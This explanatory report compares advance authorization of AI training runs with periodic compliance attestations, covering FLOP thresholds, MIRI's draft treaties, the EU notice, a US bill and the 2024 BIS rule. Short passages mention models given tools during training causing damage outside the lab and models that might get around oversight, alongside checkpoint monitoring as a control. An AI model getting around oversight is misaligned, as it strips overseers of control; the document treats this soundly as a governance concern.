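# Authorizing AI training runs in advance versus attesting to compliance afterwards

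## What is the difference between certifying a run in advance and attesting afterwards?

Governments that agree to limit AI training need a way to learn what developers are training. They could require developers to file a pre-run authorization certificate, a signed description of the planned run, for every large training run and wait for approval before starting. Or they could let runs go ahead and require a periodic attestation, a signed statement every quarter or year that the developer's activity in the period just ended complied with the rules. An agreement can use both, and several other filings fall between them in time. For AI, both instruments exist mainly on paper, in draft treaty texts and in national rules and bills that partly resemble them.

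### Training runs and the FLOP count

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called its architecture. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters using data so that the model's outputs improve. A training run is any computation that sets or changes the parameters. It may be pre-training (the long first phase on broad data), fine-tuning (later adjustment on narrower data) or reinforcement learning (adjustment based on scores for the model's attempts at tasks). Using a finished model to answer users' requests is called inference, and it does not change the parameters.

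A training run's size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps it takes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a separate quantity, measured in operations per second. In an example from Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 chip has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so it would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at that speed. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 5,300 of these chips ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely work at their peak.

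The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The model's provider must notify the European Commission and meet other special duties. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which applied until President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

Heim and Koessler defend the FLOP count for several reasons. More training compute tends to lower a model's error, and models with lower error tend to be more capable, including at dangerous tasks. The count is easy to calculate, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. A developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold will generally get a weaker model. Small companies and universities are also unaffected, because they cannot afford runs large enough to reach the threshold.

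Training compute is still a crude proxy for risk. Some large models may be harmless and some small ones dangerous, and the amount of compute needed for a given capability changes over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that pace, a capability that requires 10²⁵ FLOP when states sign a treaty would require about 6 × 10²³ three years later, well below the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours thresholds because they allow intervention before dangerous capabilities appear, therefore recommends that regulators be able to revise them quickly.

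Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, would use them as an initial filter to trigger notification and closer scrutiny. They accept precautionary restrictions above a threshold if regulators can lift them later, but they do not think compute alone should generally determine what a developer must do. A duty to notify fits this position, but a treaty that banned runs based on their FLOP count alone would rely on compute more heavily than they recommend.

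Sources also disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, since fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of in 2024. Under the EU Act's recitals, the total includes all compute used to enhance the model before deployment, including for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The wider count looks safer for a treaty. By Heim and Koessler's figures, work after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would, and a narrow count would give developers a reason to move work into uncounted phases.

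### Why a developer can state the size before launch

A filing made in advance is only useful if the developer can know roughly how big the run will be. It can, because the size follows from choices made during planning. *Thomson* (2026), *Thomson* (2026)

, a developer's technical report on a family of language models, applies the two estimation methods used for the EU Act. The architecture-based method is

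C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the total in FLOP, P the number of parameters (for some designs, only those active at each step) and D the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training data. A planned model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European line. The hardware-based method is

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that peak which the chips actually reach.

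U is the uncertain term. The Thomson team estimated 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for its larger model, using a value of U measured on the smaller one. A cautious flat assumption of 30% would have given less than half of that, and U = 1, the physical ceiling, gives 7.1 × 10²³. An honest estimate made before launch can therefore be off by a factor of two, while the ceiling is fixed once the developer has set the number of chips and days. An authority that wants to enforce a declared compute budget would do well to ask for the ceiling as well as the estimate.

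### The filings on one timeline

Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that will start on 1 April and end on 20 June. The dates and time limits below are invented, but the order of the steps applies generally.

| Filing | Date | What the developer states | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notification | 1 February | The plan: dates, compute budget, purpose | Takes note; the run may start without an answer |
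| Authorization with tacit approval | 1 February | The same plan, as a signed application | Has 30 days to object; silence permits the run |
| Authorization with explicit approval | 1 February | The same plan, as a signed application | Must answer; silence blocks the run |
| Reports during the run | 1 May, 1 June | FLOP used so far, changes to the plan | Compares progress with the plan |
| Close-out report | Early July | What the developer actually did | Compares the result with the approved plan |
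| Periodic attestation | 31 July | All activity from April to June complied | Files it, and may audit it |

Notification and the two kinds of authorization are alternatives for any given run, and the later filings can accompany any of them. A notification can also arrive after the run starts but before it finishes.

If the attestation is the only filing, the authority learns of the run four months after it began and almost six weeks after the model was complete. With a yearly attestation due at the end of January, that becomes ten months after the start. In either case, the authority can still punish a breach or restrict the finished model, but it can no longer prevent the run.

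### Plans and facts, permission and information

Deciding between certifying a run in advance and attesting afterwards involves two separate choices. The first is whether the signer describes a plan or a past fact, and the second is whether the filing is meant to obtain permission or to give information.

A developer can be required to report its plans without needing approval for them. Under Executive Order 14110, as Heim and Koessler describe it, companies had to notify the government of ongoing or planned development above the threshold, but they did not have to wait for approval. Permission for a future run can also depend on a report about a past one. For example, a treaty could bar a developer from starting its next run until the authority had accepted the close-out report on the last one. Reports filed on a regular schedule can cover plans too, as the quarterly reports that the United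 States proposed in 2024 would have done.

An advance certification states a plan, so it can be honest and still turn out wrong. If an officer attests that the company used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP last quarter when it used 6 × 10²⁵, her statement was false when she signed it. But if she certifies in February that the company will use 3 × 10²⁵ and it decides in May to double the run, her February statement may have been honest. To make the plan binding, the rules must also require the company to keep to the declared budget or apply for an amendment before exceeding it.

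Whether a developer needs permission or only has to provide information determines who is harmed by delay and neglect. An overworked authority holds up the developer if approval must be explicit, but lets through runs that nobody has examined if approval is tacit. Tacit approval resembles notification with a waiting period, except that the authority has the power to refuse the run.

### From the company officer to the treaty body

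Treaties bind states, and a developer is not normally a party to one, so filing would take two steps. An officer of the company signs the filings and sends them to the national authority, the government office that administers the domestic rules. The authority checks them and sends its own notices to the treaty body, the international organization that verifies whether states comply. If a notice is false, the other states have a claim against the government that sent it, and that government has a claim against the company and perhaps the officer.

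An agreement might require a named officer to sign, and not just the company, because knowledge of a large run is scattered. Researchers know the purpose, engineers know which chips ran and for how long, and finance staff know what the company rented from outside. An officer who must sign personally has a reason to collect this information first and to ask subordinates for written assurances. Her signature also makes it harder for the company to explain a false filing as a misunderstanding between departments. But a senior officer will often sign on the word of others, and if the penalty depends on what she knew, she has some reason to avoid learning too much. Her signature would therefore not be worth much unless the rules required an inquiry before she signed.

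A covert run is a covered run that somebody hides from the authority. The developer may leave it out of every filing or disguise it. For example, it could present a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP as four unrelated runs of 7.5 × 10²⁴, each below a threshold of 10²⁵, or label training as inference. Labeling training as inference would work well under present law. *Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of existing threshold regimes, found none that imposes any obligation on inference.

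An authorization certificate covers only the run it describes, however strict the approval. If nobody applies for a run, nothing in the system accounts for it unless another filing includes a completeness statement, in which the signer declares that no covered runs took place except those listed. Such a statement suits a periodic attestation, which already covers a whole period, though a treaty could also attach one to each application. In both cases, the statement rests on the developer's word. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all the threshold rules it reviewed rely on self-reported figures, and that none of the jurisdictions had an independent technical means of verifying that developers had disclosed the relevant runs. If a government is hiding its own run from the treaty body, a company officer's signature gives no protection.

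### No treaty is in force

As of 30 November 2026, no treaty that limits AI training is in force. The most prominent recent development is a dialogue between the United States and China, which held a first round in September within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which describe the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The quoted passages contain no compute threshold and no duty to report a run. The governments would use the incident channel to report problems that have already happened, so they would need a separate agreement to give notice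 of planned runs.

The November meetings did not visibly change this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump's position is unclear. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him telling the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". But Mint's *Trump,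 Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders want regulations. The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a news report from Taiwan.

Wider efforts are at an earlier stage. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states at a summit in Barbados to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risk (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). The United States planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, 2026). Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit that November (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).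 The four guardrails listed for the compact include openness by developers about what they know and checks by independent experts, both of which would require developers to file something (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). None of the four is a limit on training.

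## What would a developer file before a run, and who would approve it?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. Its two draft treaties describe a filing procedure in unusual detail. One accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and covers training in its Article IV. The other, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), uses much of the same wording for a coalition led by the United States and China but changes who approves a run.

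Both drafts ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any post-training run (fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on an existing model) above 10²³. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval, and the state must report it to the treaty body before it starts. Smaller runs need neither approval nor a report. The treaty body can change these thresholds later.

Scher and colleagues set the ban's threshold slightly below the compute used to train near-frontier models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because they do not expect models below the threshold to be dangerous with current algorithms. The run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier timeline would use thirty times the threshold. MIRI therefore designed its approval procedure for medium-sized runs that it considers fairly safe. A treaty that allowed frontier runs with permission could use the same procedure but would have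 to require much more of the applicant.

### A run to take through the procedure

Suppose a developer plans a language model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training data. The architecture-based formula gives its size:

C ≈ 6 × P × D = 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

The 6 covers two stages of work on each token. The chips perform about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict the token. They perform about four more to work out how each parameter should change. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, so the result is approximate even when P and D are exact.

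The developer has 512 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that peak, the chips perform about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and finish the run in 4.8 days. The run passes the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP within 14 hours, so a report filed on the second day would be too late.

The hardware also limits how far the run could grow. These chips would need 57 days at 40% of peak to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the ban applies, and almost 23 days at full speed. A treaty body could therefore rule out a banned run on this cluster if it knew the number of chips, the dates of the booking and the number format. The format matters because an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

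Scher and colleagues chose 10²² FLOP as the reporting threshold so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. They estimate that 16 H100s would take around a week to reach it. That is right if the chips run at their 16-bit peak, but at 40% of peak the same run would take about 18 days.

### What the report contains

The If Anyone Builds It draft requires the state's report to include all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The state must also give the treaty body's staff supervised access to all the data. The staff may ask for any further documents, and the treaty body may refuse the run if they do not get enough access to the data. Scher and colleagues would have the report include the training data itself, although reviewers may inspect data and code at the training facility.

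With these materials, a reviewer can check the estimate before any chip starts by working out the number of parameters from the code, counting the tokens in the data, and multiplying. A developer who wanted to declare 8.4 × 10²² FLOP for a much larger run would have to submit false code or data as well as a false number. The reviewer cannot establish from the filing that the chips will later run the code on file, so checking that requires other methods.

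Data review is harder because two trillion tokens come to roughly 8 terabytes of plain text, far more than anyone can read. Reviewers would have to search it with software and examine samples. Both drafts require a log of who viewed which data, and protections against copying. Scher and colleagues intend these safeguards to protect personal and health information, classified material, trade secrets and bank records.

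The developer may have to make other filings in advance. Under the same paper's Article V, states must keep every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and wait for approval. If the developer had to bring its 512 chips together from two sites, the transfer would need its own notice before the run could begin.

### A named officer and a stated purpose

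In both drafts, the state files the report. Article IV gives the company no role in the filing, and no company officer signs anything. A government that joined the treaty would have to pass a domestic law to get the code, the data and the estimate from its developers.

An officer's certificate could accompany the state's report. It would give the national authority a person to question if the code turned out to be incomplete, and a document to show other governments if the company had misled it. The state should still answer for the report. Otherwise, it could pass on a certificate it doubted and then blame the company.

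Article IV also does not require developers to state what the run is for, yet both drafts let the treaty's institutions make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exception can allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP with oversight, or create a presumption that a smaller run will receive approval. The institutions can't decide whether a run qualifies as medical without knowing its purpose, so applicants for these exceptions would have to state it somehow.

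For other runs, reviewers can compare the stated purpose with the rest of the filing. If a company says it is training a model to read X-rays but the data consist of computer code, it would need to explain the mismatch. But a purpose is easy to write and hard to disprove. "A general-purpose assistant" covers almost anything, and another team can fine-tune the finished model for a different use. The code and data are better evidence of what a model may be able to do.

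Asking what the developer plans to do with the model next would be more useful than asking for a broad purpose. If the developer must say in advance that it plans reinforcement learning, or that another company will continue the training, the authority can review the whole sequence together. Later events will also show whether an officer answered truthfully, which is harder to tell with a broad purpose.

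### Thirty days of silence, or two signatures on site

Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, the treaty body has 30 days to respond, and its silence counts as approval. For the example run to start on 1 June, the state would have to report it by 2 May. The treaty body can extend the period any number of times by giving notice that it needs more time. A state that thinks the delay is excessive can appeal to the Director or the Executive Council.

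The 30-day rule therefore protects developers mainly when the treaty body overlooks a filing completely. A slow treaty body can still hold up the run by sending a short letter on day 29, and Article IV sets no maximum length for an extension. Allowing only one extension, of fixed length and with written reasons, would make the wait predictable while still protecting developers from neglect.

Article IV also leaves unclear what is approved when the treaty body does not respond to an incomplete report. If the state leaves out part of the code and nobody at the treaty body opens the file, the developer could claim permission after 30 days for a run that no one had reviewed. The treaty would prevent this if it started the 30-day period only once the treaty body confirmed that the filing was complete, and limited approval to the run described in the filing.

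Scher and colleagues require inspectors representing the United States and China to be physically present at the training facility and to approve the run in writing before it starts, so approval cannot be tacit. Either government's inspectors can withhold approval or demand changes. The rule applies throughout the coalition, so a company in Brazil that wanted to train the 7-billion-parameter model would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

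The drafters chose this arrangement because they expect the two governments to distrust each other and to want to check the runs themselves. It would give each government direct knowledge of every declared run and a veto over the other's companies and everyone else's. Article IV does not require inspectors to give reasons or decide by a deadline, so a government could block a commercial rival and claim it was acting out of caution. Inspectors may not take storage devices or data out of the building, but they can remember what they read in a competitor's code.

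The inspectors must verify that the code uses only AI techniques on a whitelist kept by the treaty body. They can do that by reading the code, which is easier than judging whether the future model will be dangerous. But no developer may use a new technique in a covered run until the treaty body has added it to the whitelist. This suits MIRI, which wants to stop research that makes AI more capable. In a treaty that otherwise only limited the size of runs, the whitelist would be a large extra restriction.

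The wait in the book's draft is six times as long as the run in the worked example, and the paper's procedure sets no upper limit on the wait. Such delays would tempt developers to ask for permissions that cover many runs at once.

### Changes, checkpoints and pause orders

Engineers rarely complete a large run exactly as they planned it. Both drafts therefore have the treaty body approve a set of small modifications in advance. The developer may then make any of them during the run, and the state reports each one when it happens. Article IV gives no examples, but for the worked run the set might include replacing broken chips, skipping a corrupt batch of data, or reducing the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step.

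The treaty body may also monitor the run and ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the model's parameters at a given moment), which it can test to see what the unfinished model can do. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the body can order a pause until it considers the run safe to continue. The order can cover a whole class of runs, so a discovery in one company's model could stop similar work everywhere.

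Both drafts leave the details of monitoring to an annex that hasn't been written, and timing will be one of the difficult ones. The worked run adds about 1.75 × 10²² FLOP a day. If the treaty body took a checkpoint each day and needed a week to test it, the run would end before the first results arrived, too late for a pause order. Monitoring a run this short would let the treaty body intervene in time only if the tests take hours or the developer has agreed to stop and wait for the results.

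### When the run does not go to plan

The state must report an estimate of the total FLOP, but Article IV doesn't make that estimate a limit. Suppose the model is still improving after the planned 2 trillion tokens, and the developer continues to 3 trillion. The total rises to 1.26 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 50% more than the state reported but still well below the ban. The treaty body could argue that it had approved a different run, but its express power to order a pause depends on worrying capabilities or behaviour, so exceeding the estimate would not trigger it.

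A restart can also bring the total to 1.26 × 10²³ FLOP. If a fault ruins the model halfway through and the developer starts again from scratch, the chips perform 4.2 × 10²² FLOP for the failed attempt and 8.4 × 10²² for the successful one, but the finished model has received only the planned training. An inspector who saw only the cluster's total could not tell an honest restart from an undeclared extension. She would need the checkpoints, or logs showing how much data went into the final model.

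Most interruptions are less severe. If the developer can go back to a checkpoint from six hours earlier, repeating the lost work adds about 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 5%. A sensible filing would therefore give separate figures for the computation used to train the finished model and the total computation the chips will perform, with a margin on the total for repeated work.

Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count. Suppose the developer continues with reinforcement learning on 200 billion tokens that the model writes itself while attempting tasks. Adjusting the parameters on those tokens takes 6 × P × D, or 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Generating the tokens takes about 2 × P × D, a further 2.8 × 10²¹. Adjusting the parameters alone falls below the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP, but including generation brings the total to 1.12 × 10²², which the state must report. Generating text is inference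 by itself, but here it is a necessary part of training, so the treaty should count it.

| What the developer does | Compute | Result under Article IV |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the run as planned | 8.4 × 10²² FLOP | Needs a report and approval before the start |
| Extends the data to 3 trillion tokens | 1.26 × 10²³ FLOP | Exceeds the estimate, stays below the ban; no express rule |
| Restarts from nothing at the halfway point | 1.26 × 10²³ FLOP on the chips, 8.4 × 10²² in the finished model | No express rule on which figure counts |
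| Adds a separate reinforcement learning run of 200 billion tokens | 8.4 × 10²¹ or 1.12 × 10²² FLOP | Needs a report only if generated text counts |
| Adds a reinforcement learning run of 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.04 × 10²³ FLOP with the original run | Banned, because the post-training run exceeds 10²³ |

Scher and colleagues explain that they aimed the ban on large post-training runs at models from before the agreement. Between 50 and 100 of those had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download and modify many of them. Oddly, the ban also forbids 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning on the new model in the worked example, while a fresh pre-training run of that size would only need approval.

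Small additions create the opposite problem. If each round of reinforcement learning counts as its own run, ten rounds of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would each stay below the reporting threshold but together more than double the model's training compute. A filing that tracked each model's cumulative total would reveal the increase. The developer would declare 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, add every later stage to that figure, and report again at agreed intervals.

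The authority could approve the declared compute budget plus a margin of, say, 10%. The run in the worked example would then have to stop at 9.2 × 10²² FLOP unless the developer had obtained an amendment. It would reach that limit about half a day after the planned finish, too soon for a new 30-day review. The developer would do better to ask at the start for permission to continue to 3 trillion tokens under stated conditions. The authority could then approve or refuse the extension along with the rest of the plan.

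Both drafts cover runs that turn out to exceed a threshold. A state that discovers one must report it and halt it if it is still going, and the run may resume only with the treaty body's approval. This would apply to a project that began at 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, too small to report, and grew past 10²². A developer who has made an honest mistake therefore has a lawful way to come forward, although the drafts do not guarantee lenient treatment.

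### The European notice, which needs no approval

The European Union already requires an early filing for large models, though it differs from the MIRI procedure on almost every point. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after its model meets the 10²⁵ FLOP condition for systemic risk or "it becomes known that it will be met".

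The second alternative can make the notice due before the run starts, depending on when the company knew that the model would cross the threshold. The run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, starts on 1 April and ends on 20 June. If the company settled the number of parameters and tokens on 1 February, it knew then, and the notice was due by 15 February, about six weeks before the start. If it had not decided how long to train, the two weeks might start only when the run passed 10²⁵ FLOP, around 27 April at a steady pace. The notice would then be due around 11 May, about six weeks after the start.

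This gives a company some reason to plan in stages and delay the decision that would trigger the reporting deadline. A treaty could avoid the problem by tying the duty to an event an outsider can date, such as the start of the run or the reservation of the chips. MIRI's wording does this by requiring a report "prior to initiation".

The European notice also requires much less information. The company must show that the model meets the condition, which for compute could take little more than the calculation above. Article 52 does not require the code or the data. The company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its classification and the resulting duties, but Article 52 gives the Commission no power to delay the training. The Commission can also designate a model that no one has reported, once it learns of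 it, and it publishes a list of the models with systemic risk.

The run in the worked example would not require this notice because it is about 120 times too small. In a treaty, a rule like Article 52 would be an easy way to learn that runs large enough to qualify are under way, but it would not provide a way to stop them.

### The permit in the American bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House, S. 5493 in the Senate), which would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, and the department's secretary would adjust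 that figure every year. Counting integer operations includes the part of the arithmetic that chips can do in whole numbers, which a count of floating-point operations alone would miss.

Under Sanders and Casar's proposal, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until the new department had its staff and its safety rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the pause would last until the department had clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

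What a developer would have to file after the pause is less certain, because published accounts differ on which activities would need approval. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes federal approval before an advanced system is deployed. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need authorization to develop or distribute such models and approval to deploy them, and could lose their authorization to operate if they broke the law. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a permitting process that would give laboratories credentials to work on advanced AI.

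Approval before deployment comes after the run, when the model already exists and someone could steal it or use it inside the company. A licence for the company comes before the run, but the company might then train several models without describing any of them beforehand. Only approval for each run would work like MIRI's Article IV. The possible loss of authorization to operate suggests a licence for the company, perhaps combined with a review of each model, but the accounts leave this unclear.

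A licensing system would need some other way to learn about individual runs. Wilkins reports that laboratories would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. Officials could then look for runs themselves instead of waiting for filings. They would also have to recognize what they found, which would be easier if they had a description of the planned run.

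The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Both versions remain in committee and will lapse when Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold the majority, and some of them want to put a pause at the top of the agenda. But The Standard notes that President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, and he could veto the bill.

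### Dangers that nobody can see before the run

A certificate describes a model that does not exist yet, so critics can fairly object that the model's dangers will appear only during training, after the plan has been approved. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft, accept that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. They would prefer to limit models by those abilities, but they use compute because that measure is available.

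The objection is right about what a certificate can prove. An officer can truthfully certify the code, the data and the budget, but not that the model will be harmless. If a form asked her to certify that, she would either express false confidence or submit an answer carefully worded by lawyers. The filing can still stop a run that is too large or that uses a forbidden technique. It also lets the treaty body know which run to watch and where to ask for a checkpoint.

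Some dangers during training are also foreseeable because they come from the conditions of the run. In reinforcement learning, a developer may let the model use software tools or connect to other computers, so the model could do damage outside the laboratory before it is released. The developer knows in advance which tools and connections it will provide and how it intends to cut them off. Article IV does not list these details among the contents of the report. The treaty body could demand them as additional documents, but they belong in the standard filing.

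Engineers in other dangerous industries use a broader document, the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, which it defines to include training and fine-tuning. A developer would have to justify training the model before anyone asked whether it was acceptable to release it.

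For the worked run, the developer could argue in a first safety case that the model is unlikely to be much more capable than the many existing models of similar size, because it would be trained on similar data with familiar methods. Approval of that case would cover the run only until just before reinforcement learning, when the developer would have to stop and submit a second case with test results from the model itself. Stopping there is better than stopping in the middle of pre-training because the model is about to start acting on tasks, possibly with tools.

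Developers' own compliance procedures do not yet provide a safety case before each stage of training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses and reduces severe risks under the EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law. The process covers externally deployed models and, in some cases, models used internally, where the concern is that they might get around oversight. On that wording, a model still in training would fall outside the process unless OpenAI was already using it. A treaty that required a safety case before each stage would therefore require the analysis earlier.

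The comparison with existing models also gets weaker as runs get larger. A developer attempting the largest run yet has no earlier model of that size for comparison, so the first safety case would depend more on containment and later ones more on tests. The authority would need to pause the run more often and have enough skilled staff to judge the results, and the developer's chips might sit idle during the pauses.

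## What would a periodic attestation say, and which laws come close?

A periodic attestation describes work that has already happened, so its signer can rely on records instead of a plan. For example, the signer can report how fast the company's engineers measured the chips running, which an applicant can only estimate. An attestation can therefore be much more exact than an application, provided the rules require exact facts.

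### What the officer signs

Suppose an officer signs this sentence in July: "From April to June, the company complied with the agreement in all material respects." In October an inspector finds a reinforcement learning run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the company never reported. The officer replies that she regarded it as inference, because the chips spent most of their time generating text. Her sentence was an opinion about how the rules applied to the facts. To show that she lied, the inspector would have to prove what the rules meant and what she believed about them.

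She would have less room to argue if she had signed a statement that the company carried out exactly two runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, counting generated text. The logs of a third such run would prove the statement false, whatever she called the run, though she might still show that she had made an honest mistake.

The same choice of wording arises in every part of the document. In this example the treaty's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP.

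| Part | Wording that is hard to disprove | Wording that a record can contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Period | "The second quarter" | 1 April to 30 June inclusive, starting where the last attestation ended |
| Coverage | "The company" | The company, its subsidiaries, and all chips that they owned, rented or paid others to run |
| Finished runs | "All large runs had approval" | Run A: approval number, site, 1 April to 20 June, 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, calculated from chip logs |
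| Runs under way | "Other work is in progress" | Run B: began 21 June, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 30 June, 4 × 10²⁵ planned |
| Completeness | "We know of no violations" | No other run above 10²⁴ FLOP took place on these chips |
| Signer's knowledge | "To the best of my knowledge" | I compared the site logs with the cloud invoices, and the heads of research and engineering each gave me a signed list of runs |
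| Records | "Records are available" | The company will keep the logs, invoices, code and checkpoints at a named site for five years |

An attestation that counts only the compute used within its own period can miss a run that spans two periods. Suppose a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP uses half its compute before 30 June and half after. In quarterly attestations, the company would report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP twice, and neither figure would pass the threshold. Yearly attestations would have the same gap at the end of December. The signer should therefore give each run's total compute since it began, and list any unfinished run that the company expects to pass the threshold.

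The list should also include runs well below the threshold. If the form covered only runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer who disguised one large run as four small ones would have nothing to list. With a listing floor of 10²⁴ FLOP, all four would appear, and the authority could ask why they used the same data in the same months. The lower floor lengthens the form only for companies that train at this scale.

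Checking the listed runs can never prove the completeness statement true, because a single unlisted run would make it false. The authority would learn more if the company also accounted for the rest of its computing. Suppose the company has 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, they could perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP between April and June. Runs A and B used 3.6 × 10²⁵ of that. The remaining 2.6 × 10²⁵ would be enough for another covered run, so the officer should state how much of it went to small experiments, how much went to serving customers, and how much was unused.

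An honest signer who has looked into the matter can fairly write "to the best of my knowledge," but the phrase also protects a signer who has not looked. If the attestation describes what the signer read and whom she asked, others can check her inquiry. Suppose she claims to have compared the logs with the invoices, but the finance department never sent her the invoices. The authority can then prove her claim false without showing that she knew about any hidden run.

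### The quarterly report that the United States proposed in 2024

The closest any government has come to requiring regular filings about individual training runs is a rule that never took effect. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the U.S. Department of Commerce agency that handles export controls, published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The rule would have implemented the reporting requirements in Executive Order 14110. BIS had sent companies a single mandatory survey that January, and the rule would have replaced it with quarterly filings.

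A training run of more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations would have triggered the duty, and so would acquiring or building a cluster with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second. About 101,000 H100s reach that speed at 16-bit precision. At 40% of peak, they would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, so a company could finish a reportable run about a month after reporting a new cluster.

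BIS defined training broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, since counting them as one could halve the total. Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations, and BIS planned a separate survey for them. In its proposal (Federal Register, 2024), BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

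Companies would have filed by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, each time identifying activities planned for the next six months. Because the windows overlapped, a run planned in March for 1 September would have appeared in both the April and July notices. After each notice, BIS would have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. It would also have had 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to answer any request for clarification.

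The questions had to cover ongoing and planned training, the security of the training process, who held the finished model's parameters, and the results of tests in which experts try to make the model misbehave. BIS could add other questions, but it did not commit to asking how many operations a finished run had used, which would show whether a company had kept to its plan.

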